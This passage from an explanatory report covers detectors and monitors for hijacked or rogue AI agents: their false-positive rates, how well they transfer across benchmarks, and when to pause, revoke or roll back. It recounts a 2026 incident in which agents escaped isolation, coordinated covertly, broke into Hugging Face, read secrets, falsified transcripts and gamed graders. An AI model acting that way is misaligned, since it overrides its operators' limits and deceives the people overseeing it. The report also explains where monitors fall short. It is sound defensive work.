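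This happens because the detectors did not learn during training how to handle an unknown tool. The logistic regression scores a session by adding a part for tool counts to a part for behaviour. If it recognises none of the tools, every count is zero, so the tool part is the same for all sessions and only the behaviour weights affect the ranking. Those weights were fitted to work alongside the tool counts, and on their own they rank sessions worse than weights fitted to behaviour alone.

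The added number can also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues tested the detector on a domain with entirely new tools, the number multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven, which pushed many harmless sessions over the threshold. In the experiment with hidden names, the false-positive rate rose from 19 to 66 per cent.

The recurrent network learns a list of numbers for each tool name during training and uses one extra list for any unknown tool. No training session contained an unknown tool, so the network never learned useful values for the extra list. When all the tool names were hidden, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5 to 74 per cent.

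A simple change to the training largely fixed this. The researchers replaced a random 20 per cent of the tool names in the training sessions with the unknown-tool marker, a technique called dropout, so the network had to learn to score sessions without them. The new version's AUROC was still 0.794 with every name hidden, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. It did at least as well as the original when all the tools were familiar.

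Dropout doesn't solve every problem that a new setting creates. The detector based on step embeddings could represent any tool name because it used a general text encoder. Abbasi and colleagues tested it on each of five domains in turn after training it on the other four. Its AUROC stayed above 0.9, but its old threshold no longer worked. In three domains its false-positive rate rose from 0.1 per cent to between 5 and 11 per cent, and in the other two its recall fell to 35 and 62 per cent.

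They also tried resetting thresholds on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain to bring the number of alerts back to its old level. The detector with tool counts still had false-positive rates of 22 to 31 per cent. The recurrent network's recall fell to between 12 and 27 per cent when they applied the method at a 2 per cent attack rate. Resetting a threshold can limit the number of alerts, but it doesn't improve how the detector ranks sessions.

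Some of the trained detectors also leaned on a cue that attackers can control, which makes their recall less dependable.

### Scores on a second benchmark

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. To check whether AgentDojo was too hard, Abbasi and colleagues trained the same types of detector on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
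|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word counts | 0.520 | 0.996 |

The word counter was nearly perfect when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but useless when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of ordinary training sessions and under 5 per cent of hijacked ones, because the generator used a different template for each category. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in nearly every hijacked session and in no harmless one. A detector can score highly on either benchmark by learning how the data was generated, without learning much about how hijacked agents behave.

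AlignmentCheck did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. It checks whether an action serves the user's request, which may be a more general sign of hijacking than particular words or tools. The experiment can't confirm this explanation. Meta had also already tested AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, so its prompt may suit that benchmark unusually well.

AlignmentCheck with Llama would raise mostly false alerts. It flagged 90 per cent of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17 per cent of harmless ones. If 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, its precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, would be 9.6 per cent. With Claude, the false-positive rate was 3.8 per cent and the precision 32 per cent, but the interval for that precision ran from 20 to 59 per cent because there were so few harmless sessions. On AgentDrift, the Claude version had a precision of only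 5.4 per cent.

These figures leave out sessions in which an attack failed. AlignmentCheck flagged 21 per cent of those sessions with Llama and 6 per cent with Claude. These flags are false alarms for a team that only wants to find stolen invoices, but a security team might also want to know about failed attacks.

### False alarms on ordinary tool results

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found similar problems in fifteen detectors that screen single tool results. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, without running a language model. All the results were harmless because they contained no planted attacks, but the detectors' default thresholds flagged between 0 and 93 per cent of them, depending on the detector. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the highest possible.

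The flag rate on ordinary text was a poor guide to the rate on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5 per cent of web pages but 30 per cent of AgentDojo tool results. Because most AgentDojo tasks involve several tool results, it would have interrupted 69 per cent of them.

Liu then added known attacks and adjusted each threshold to give a 1 per cent false-positive rate. PIGuard caught 95 per cent of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2 per cent in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also included many of the attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those no more often than texts it had not been trained on (52 against 56 per cent). The form of the training examples therefore seems to matter more than whether they contain the same attacks. The best detector on both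 agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on text that looked like an agent's inputs, and caught 82 per cent of injections in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench.

The ranking of detectors by false-positive rate was more consistent across the two agent benchmarks than the ranking by recall. Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.67 for false-positive rates and 0.28 for recall. An operator might therefore learn from someone else's test results which detectors raise the most false alarms, but should be more cautious about using them to judge which detectors catch the most attacks. Liu used only fixed attacks and set each threshold on the same harmless data used for testing, so recall in practice would probably be lower.

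### Advice for testers, and the study's limits

Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting precision at several stated attack rates, such as 1 and 10 per cent, along with the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless session. Testers should fix thresholds before they see the test data, measure tool coverage, and include a test in which many tools are new. Comparing the detector with a simple word counter can show whether word counts alone are enough to detect the attacks in a benchmark, and changing the cues an attacker controls can show how much the detector relies on them. If a detector fails on a second benchmark, training it on that benchmark helps show whether the task itself is too hard or the detector's earlier training did not transfer. The same tests should apply to monitors that need no training.

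For operators, the main advice is to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts.

The study's exact figures may not apply to other detectors or companies. AgentDrift is synthetic and comes from a single generator, and its domains share no tools, which is an extreme case. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one AgentDojo environment at a time, counting tools did not consistently make the detector worse than using behaviour alone. They tested transfer in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks, which differ in too many ways to tell which difference caused the failure. GPT-4o produced 81 per cent of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions.

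Most of the analyses repeated work whose approximate results the researchers already knew. The AlignmentCheck analysis was the only one they had fully planned before they had any results. They ran AlignmentCheck on finished sessions and without Prompt Guard, so they did not test LlamaFirewall as Meta designed it.

### Reducing the number of alerts

Correlating signals, so that an alert requires evidence from more than one detector, can reduce false alarms. The company with a million sessions could add a second detector with the same 90 per cent recall and 1 per cent false-positive rate. If the detectors' errors are independent, both will flag 81 of the hijacked sessions and about 100 harmless ones, which raises precision from 0.9 per cent to 45 per cent.

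Errors are seldom fully independent, though. The office that changes accountants might trigger both a detector for unfamiliar recipients and one for unusual volumes. If the second detector flags a quarter of the harmless sessions flagged by the first, about 2,500 false alarms remain and precision is only 3 per cent. Correlating signals therefore works best when their false alarms have different causes.

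A baseline for each agent can also help, if the agent does a narrower range of work than a person. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) describes a trial that summarised each agent with more than 30 features, including the data it accessed, the form of its database queries and its network addresses. Clustering similar agents made it possible to spot those that differed significantly from the rest. The method could reveal agents with excessive permissions as well as hijacked ones, but missing log entries limited what it could detect.

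New agents have no past behavior to compare against. Salesforce's practitioners expect about 14 days of extra alerts for each new agent. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a summary of current practice, notes that no published study has established how long this period should be. Anything an attacker does during this period may also become part of the baseline for normal behavior.

Staged triage adds a slower or more expensive check of the 10,089 flagged sessions before a person sees them. Levi's *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage* describes such a system for the company's own security alerts, which had reached several hundred a day. An agent collects relevant logs and guidance, assesses each alert and assigns a confidence level to its assessment. People handle the low-confidence cases and spot-check the others.

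Levi reports that the agent agreed with human analysts about 95 per cent of the time on past cases. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those cases were real attacks. If 1 per cent were real and the analysts judged every case correctly, a program that dismissed every alert would agree with them 99 per cent of the time. The share of real attacks that the agent caught would be more informative.

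Operators can also set the threshold by how many alerts their analysts can review. If the company's team can review 200 of the million sessions, the detector flags only the 200 with the highest scores. Precision then can't exceed 50 per cent, because only 100 sessions were hijacked. If 30 of those are among the 200, precision is 15 per cent and the team misses the other 70. The workload is predictable, but the number of missed attacks depends on how well the detector ranks sessions, and the team can't tell how well it does so from the alerts alone.

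*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. As a compromise, it proposes a waiting-time policy.

### Salesforce's 30 alerts a day

Salesforce has reported one of the few figures from a large deployment. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a conference talk in March (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), described a system that reduces about 1.8 million daily prompts to fewer than 30 alerts for people to investigate. The system monitors Agentforce, the platform on which Salesforce's customers build their own agents, without reading their prompts.

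According to notes made from the talk's transcript, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, over 12,000 different agents run each day across 55,000 customer organisations. The system keeps baselines for users, agents and organisations, and measures how many standard deviations a session lies from each. Its features include the number of database calls, the proportion of the available data that an agent reads, and how rarely agents access the fields it opens. The system combines the three scores, so a session that is unusual for the user but normal for the agent and the organisation gets a lower priority.

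The team expected attackers to write complicated database queries, so it built a program to measure query complexity. It abandoned this feature because the agents write the queries themselves, and the measure mostly reflected the agent's design. Simple counts worked better and were easier to explain. A language model now turns each alert's numbers into a plain-English explanation for the investigator.

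Early logs also recorded what had happened without identifying both the user and the agent responsible. The security team had to work with the engineers to add those details before it could distinguish a busy user from a compromised agent. At the time of the talk, the system processed records in batches, so alerts arrived 12 to 24 hours after the session.

The notes describe 30 alerts from 1.8 million prompts as a signal-to-noise ratio of about 60,000 to 1. This ratio compares the number of prompts with the number of alerts. It does not measure precision, which is the share of alerts that are real attacks. The ratio would be the same whether all 30 alerts were real or none were, so a program that picked 30 prompts at random each day would also achieve it.

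The figures imply a very low false-positive rate. Even if every alert were false, the system would flag only about 0.0017 per cent of prompts. But an operator can make the alert rate as low as they like by raising the threshold, and the system will then miss more attacks. If attackers sent 180 malicious prompts a day, or 0.01 per cent of the total, and each alert covered one prompt, 30 alerts could catch at most a sixth of them.

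To measure precision, Salesforce would need to record which alerts were real, and the team was still developing a process for this in March. The team also planned to have a red team attack the system in a controlled environment. That could provide an estimate of recall, at least for the kinds of attack the red team tries.

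## From alert to response

Salesforce's alerts arrived 12 to 24 hours after the session. That may be soon enough to change a stolen password, restore a deleted message from a backup or reverse a change to an address book, but it is too late to recall an email.

### When to run the check

An operator can run the same detector after a session, alongside it, or before each action. For Tuesday's hijacked session, the choice makes this difference:

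| Check | When the firm learns of the theft | What it can still do | Delay for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review after the session | hours later | warn the builder, look for other victims | none |
| Alert during the session | seconds after the email leaves | stop any further emails | none |
| Hold each action until it passes | before the email leaves | block the email | a wait at every held action |

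The delay can be small if a model does the checking. AlignmentCheck's two published checks took an average of 1.2 seconds each, so holding all seven of Tuesday's tool calls would add about eight seconds, and holding only the two that send mail would add 2.4. A person would take much longer to approve each call, and someone who approves dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them.

Holding only the irreversible actions is therefore an obvious compromise, and operators have some control over which actions are irreversible. If the mail server delays every outgoing message by ten minutes, the firm can still cancel an email when an alert arrives a few minutes late.

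This compromise can fail because a reversible action can prepare the way for an irreversible one. In the theft that began with a change of address on Monday, a rule that holds only irreversible actions would have let the change through, because the firm could have reversed it at any time. That change made Tuesday's email to "the accountant" look correct.

### Measuring how early a detector fires

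Recall doesn't show whether a detector fires in time, since an alert at the last step counts as much as one at the first. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of timing. Let *r* be the first step at which an agent goes rogue, meaning that it departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. Let *d* be the step at which the detector first raises an alert.

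The intervention gap is the average of *d* − *r* over the rogue sessions that the detector flags. The early intervention rate is the share of those sessions in which *r* ≤ *d* ≤ *r* + 3. An alert before step *r* does not count as an early intervention, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet.

Suppose a detector watches five sessions of 20 steps each, and in every one the agent starts copying out customer data at step 8.

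| Session | First alert | Gap | Early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 8 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | step 10 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | step 20 | 12 | no, too late |
| 4 | step 3 | −5 | no, a false alarm |
| 5 | none | – | – |

The early intervention rate is two out of four, or 50 per cent, and the intervention gap is 9/4, or 2.25 steps. Neither figure includes the session that the detector missed. Multiplying the early intervention rate by the recall of 80 per cent gives the share of all rogue sessions that the detector caught early, which is 40 per cent. The gap can also mislead by itself, because one alert five steps too soon and another five steps too late average to a perfect score of zero.

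In StepShield, the detector sees each step before the agent carries it out, so an alert at step 8 could prevent all the harm. An alert at step 11 also counts as early, even though the agent has already carried out steps 8, 9 and 10. That delay may be acceptable when an agent is slowly copying a large database, but if the harm is a single email, the alert comes too late to prevent it.

### Pattern rules and a language-model judge

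Felicia and colleagues tested four detectors on 216 runs of coding agents, half of them rogue. The first searched the text of each step for 847 suspicious patterns, and the second enforced 23 categories of written constraints. The third was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which judged each step in context. The fourth applied the pattern rules first and passed uncertain steps to the language model. The last column is the early intervention rate multiplied by recall.

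| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate | Gap in steps | Rogue runs caught early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 | 20% |
| Written constraints | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 | 2% |
| Language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 | 85% |
| Rules, then judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 | 30% |

The timing of the pattern rules was no better than chance, given that a detector that flagged every run at a random step would have an early intervention rate of 0.24. The rules flagged almost as many clean runs as rogue ones, and in the rogue runs they fired an average of five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Much of their recall evidently came from flagging harmless code in rogue runs. Using them as the first stage also made the judge's timing worse, because their early false alarms came before the judge could give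 a verdict.

Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight, but the rules they assembled are a limited basis for such a broad claim. A rule that confirms a refund has a recorded identity check, as in *NOMOS*, doesn't depend on suspicious-looking text and may time its alerts much better.

The judge's results are also less certain than they appear in the table. On a larger set of 1,278 paired runs, its recall was 62 per cent and its false-positive rate 36.4 per cent. If 8.1 per cent of runs were rogue, as in StepShield's main test set, about 60 per cent of its alerts would be real at the rates in the table, but only 13 per cent at the rates from the larger set. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because they built it from incident templates they had not used to develop the detectors. They say the clean runs in the larger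 set are unusually hard for the judge. That could explain the extra false alarms, but not the lower recall, which depends only on the rogue runs.

On the larger set, 59 per cent of the judge's detections came within the three-step window, and only 34 per cent within one step. Its early intervention rate fell from 0.71 on runs of up to eight steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20 steps. Giving it the whole history of a run made its timing slightly worse than giving it the previous five steps.

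Language models wrote all the runs from instructions that specified the violation and the step at which to commit it. The instructions drew on 127 incident patterns, some of which the researchers had seen in real deployments, but the runs switch abruptly from good to bad behaviour. A real agent may go wrong gradually, and then people could reasonably disagree about which step was *r*.

### Predicting misconduct before it happens

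An even earlier alert would come before the agent has broken any rule. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict misconduct from the steps that lead up to it. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes the criteria, adjusts the weights in the scoring scheme and discusses how well applicants fit particular professors. Each step is normal, but together they make it easier to favour candidates whom certain professors have already chosen.

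The benchmark has 1,000 trajectories of five to ten steps, in pairs that share a task. One trajectory in each pair is ethical, and the other serves a hidden objective. The monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical one and predicts how the trajectory will end.

| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model | 0.667 |
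| Three safety classifiers (Qwen3Guard) | 0.18–0.26 |

Half the trajectories are unethical, so a monitor that always predicts misconduct has a precision of 50 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 0.667. Qwen3-0.6B scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, so it probably predicted misconduct every time. The safety classifiers scored far lower because they detect open violations, and these trajectories contain none up to the point of prediction. The human score is probably a little high, since the researchers dropped annotators whose F1 was below 0.3.

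In a further test, no model was reliable when only 8 per cent of trajectories were unethical. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31 per cent of the unethical cases. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14 per cent, but about two thirds of its alerts were false. Models usually made worse predictions when they were allowed to reason before answering. They tended to accept anything that looked like a formal procedure, or to judge each step separately and miss the pattern across steps.

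GPT-5-mini generated the trajectories, so real misconduct may leave different early signs. A prediction is weak grounds for stopping an agent that has done nothing wrong, but it could still justify closer oversight, such as holding the agent's next irreversible action until someone has checked it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had several weeks of early signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The agents got out of their isolated environment while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

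METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

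OpenAI published its account of the incident in August as the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The message board was in an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. The table lists the main events and when someone first noticed each one.

| What the agents did | When | Who noticed, and when | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another in the shared store | from 12 May | an OpenAI team, around 26 May | the team saw an agent doing it |
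| Reached the internet through the store | 26 May | the same team, at about the same time | the team saw forbidden connections |
| Took administrator control of the store | 26 June | OpenAI's responders, 5 July | the store had stopped working |
| Probed the research network | by 27 June | OpenAI's responders, 27 June | a security alert |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July | automated triage of security records |
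| Took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | 19 July | OpenAI's responders, 19 July | an alert about unusual account activity |

OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got in.

### Why the early alerts did not stop it

OpenAI doesn't say what the team that saw the message board in late May did about it. People who received the 27 June alert investigated and traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They found that its agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

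OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One plausible explanation is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so signs of an attack would have looked like part of the test. The alert alone was not enough to determine whether the activity was acceptable, because that depended on what the test permitted.

On 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought the store down. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that someone had taken over the store. They took it offline, kept a copy of its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI reported the flaw to the store's developer on 6 July and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

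The responders treated the incident as a software fault, and their repair was quick and sensible for that kind of problem. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although the responders of 27 June had already found it. Rebuilding the store also could not undo what a model had learned. The internal research model behind most of the later attack had been in training while its agents had access to the board and the internet. Its agents soon found a new way to leave messages.

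OpenAI was not yet reading these agents' reasoning as they worked. The monitoring it described in March focused on internal coding agents and mostly did not cover research runs like this one. The reasoning did contain relevant evidence, since METR found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

OpenAI could also have guessed which runs to watch. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that worked for longer were more likely to join the discussion.

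### How each company found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separates real signals from daily noise in the company's security records, and a combination of these signals revealed the attack. The agents had spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. When the company announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried it out but not which model powered the system.

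OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about unusual account activity in its research systems. At first, nothing linked the activity to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors.

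OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside account, and reported them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its own systems. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's software store. The companies could identify the attacker only after comparing their records.

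OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and later contributed to Hugging Face's longer post-mortem, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took between 9 and 13 July, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of 2.7 actions a minute.

### What OpenAI changed

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now pages staff who can end the experiment, at any hour. The most important change is probably that OpenAI expects them to pause the activity by default if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under the new rule they should have paused the run.

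OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. If both periods ran to their limit, agents working at the average pace of the July attack could take about 160 more actions. A response in that time would still have been fast enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents needed almost 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator access across several systems, but it would be much too slow to stop an email from being sent.

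Other changes address the gaps that the incident exposed:

- OpenAI has extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to training runs and tests, and wants to cover every model that has access to tools.
- It is defining which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents, and who may decide to stop a run.
- It is building tools to stop every run of a given test or agent at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page.

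OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company improved its methods after studying this incident, so, as with any replay of past cases, the result may not carry over to new ones. The security team would also have had to act on the page. The alert of 27 June reached people two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue.

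OpenAI also tested a check that it already offers in its coding product. The check holds tool calls that need extra permissions until a second model has reviewed them. In preliminary experiments on recordings of the attack, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording.

### Pausing, revoking and isolating

Pausing an agent prevents its next action and keeps its current state for inspection. It works best when the agent can resume afterwards, but it can cause problems in the middle of a task. For example, if an assistant is paused after moving half of a firm's contacts to a new address book, both books are left incomplete.

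A pause doesn't help if someone else already has a password or key that the agent exposed. The firm then has to revoke it everywhere and issue a new one, so it needs to know what the agent took. On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them create administrator credentials for OpenAI's software store. Nobody knew about the theft, so the key still worked on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found it among leftover files and regained control of the store.

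Isolation cuts off an agent's connections while the rest of the system keeps running. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access before the incident, but they could reach a shared service that had it. During the response, OpenAI cut its research environment off from that service and initially blocked all outgoing connections. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down every run of the research model's family, but OpenAI found one more version on 29 July. An operator needs a complete list of its running agents to isolate them all, and OpenAI apparently lacked one.

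### Rollback and evidence

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised, and OpenAI began rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. Rollback can't retrieve data that has already left the system, so both companies also had to replace credentials.

The operator also has to choose the right point to restore to. If the office manager's firm restores its systems to Tuesday morning, the stranger's address will still be in the contacts, and the next bill will go to him too. The firm has to restore them to a point before Monday's change. If a detector tends to fire late, its first alert is a poor guide to that point, so someone usually has to trace the problem back through the records.

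Rebuilding a machine can destroy those records, so it helps to copy them first. OpenAI's responders found the link to Hugging Face in files they had preserved from the outside account. Hugging Face used more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agents had touched and which of their actions were decoys. It analyzed the log with language models and finished in hours instead of the days it would normally have needed.

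Investigators also have to consider that agents may have falsified records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different records or different runs.

### The cost of stopping legitimate work

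Every response also stops some harmless sessions. If the office manager's firm runs 50 sessions a day and pauses each one its monitor flags, a false-positive rate of 5.6 per cent causes about three needless pauses a day. A rate of 36.4 per cent, which the judge had on the larger StepShield set, causes about 18. If each pause takes ten minutes to sort out, the firm loses half an hour a day at the lower rate and three hours at the higher one.

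During its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attackers' log with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

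Whether a response is worth its cost depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss if nobody acts, *q* the share of that loss that acting now would still prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless session. Stopping is worthwhile on average if *pqL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *qL*)

Suppose a needless pause costs the firm $10 and a misdirected invoice costs it $1,000. If the monitor holds the email before it leaves, *q* is 1 and the firm should pause whenever *p* is above about 1 per cent, so it can accept a monitor whose alerts are nearly all false. The earlier example's detector, with a precision of 0.9 per cent, would fall just below this threshold. If only a tenth of the loss is still preventable when the alert comes, the threshold rises to 9 per cent.

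More drastic responses need stronger evidence. If shutting down every assistant in a large company cost $20,000 and would prevent the same $1,000 loss, the company should be 95 per cent sure before doing it. It could hold one email on weak evidence, revoke the assistant's credentials if a second check also raised an alert, and shut down every assistant only when many were clearly involved. Once the email has gone, a pause can't prevent the loss on that invoice (*q* is 0), so even a certain alert doesn't justify one for that purpose, and the company can only protect the next invoice.
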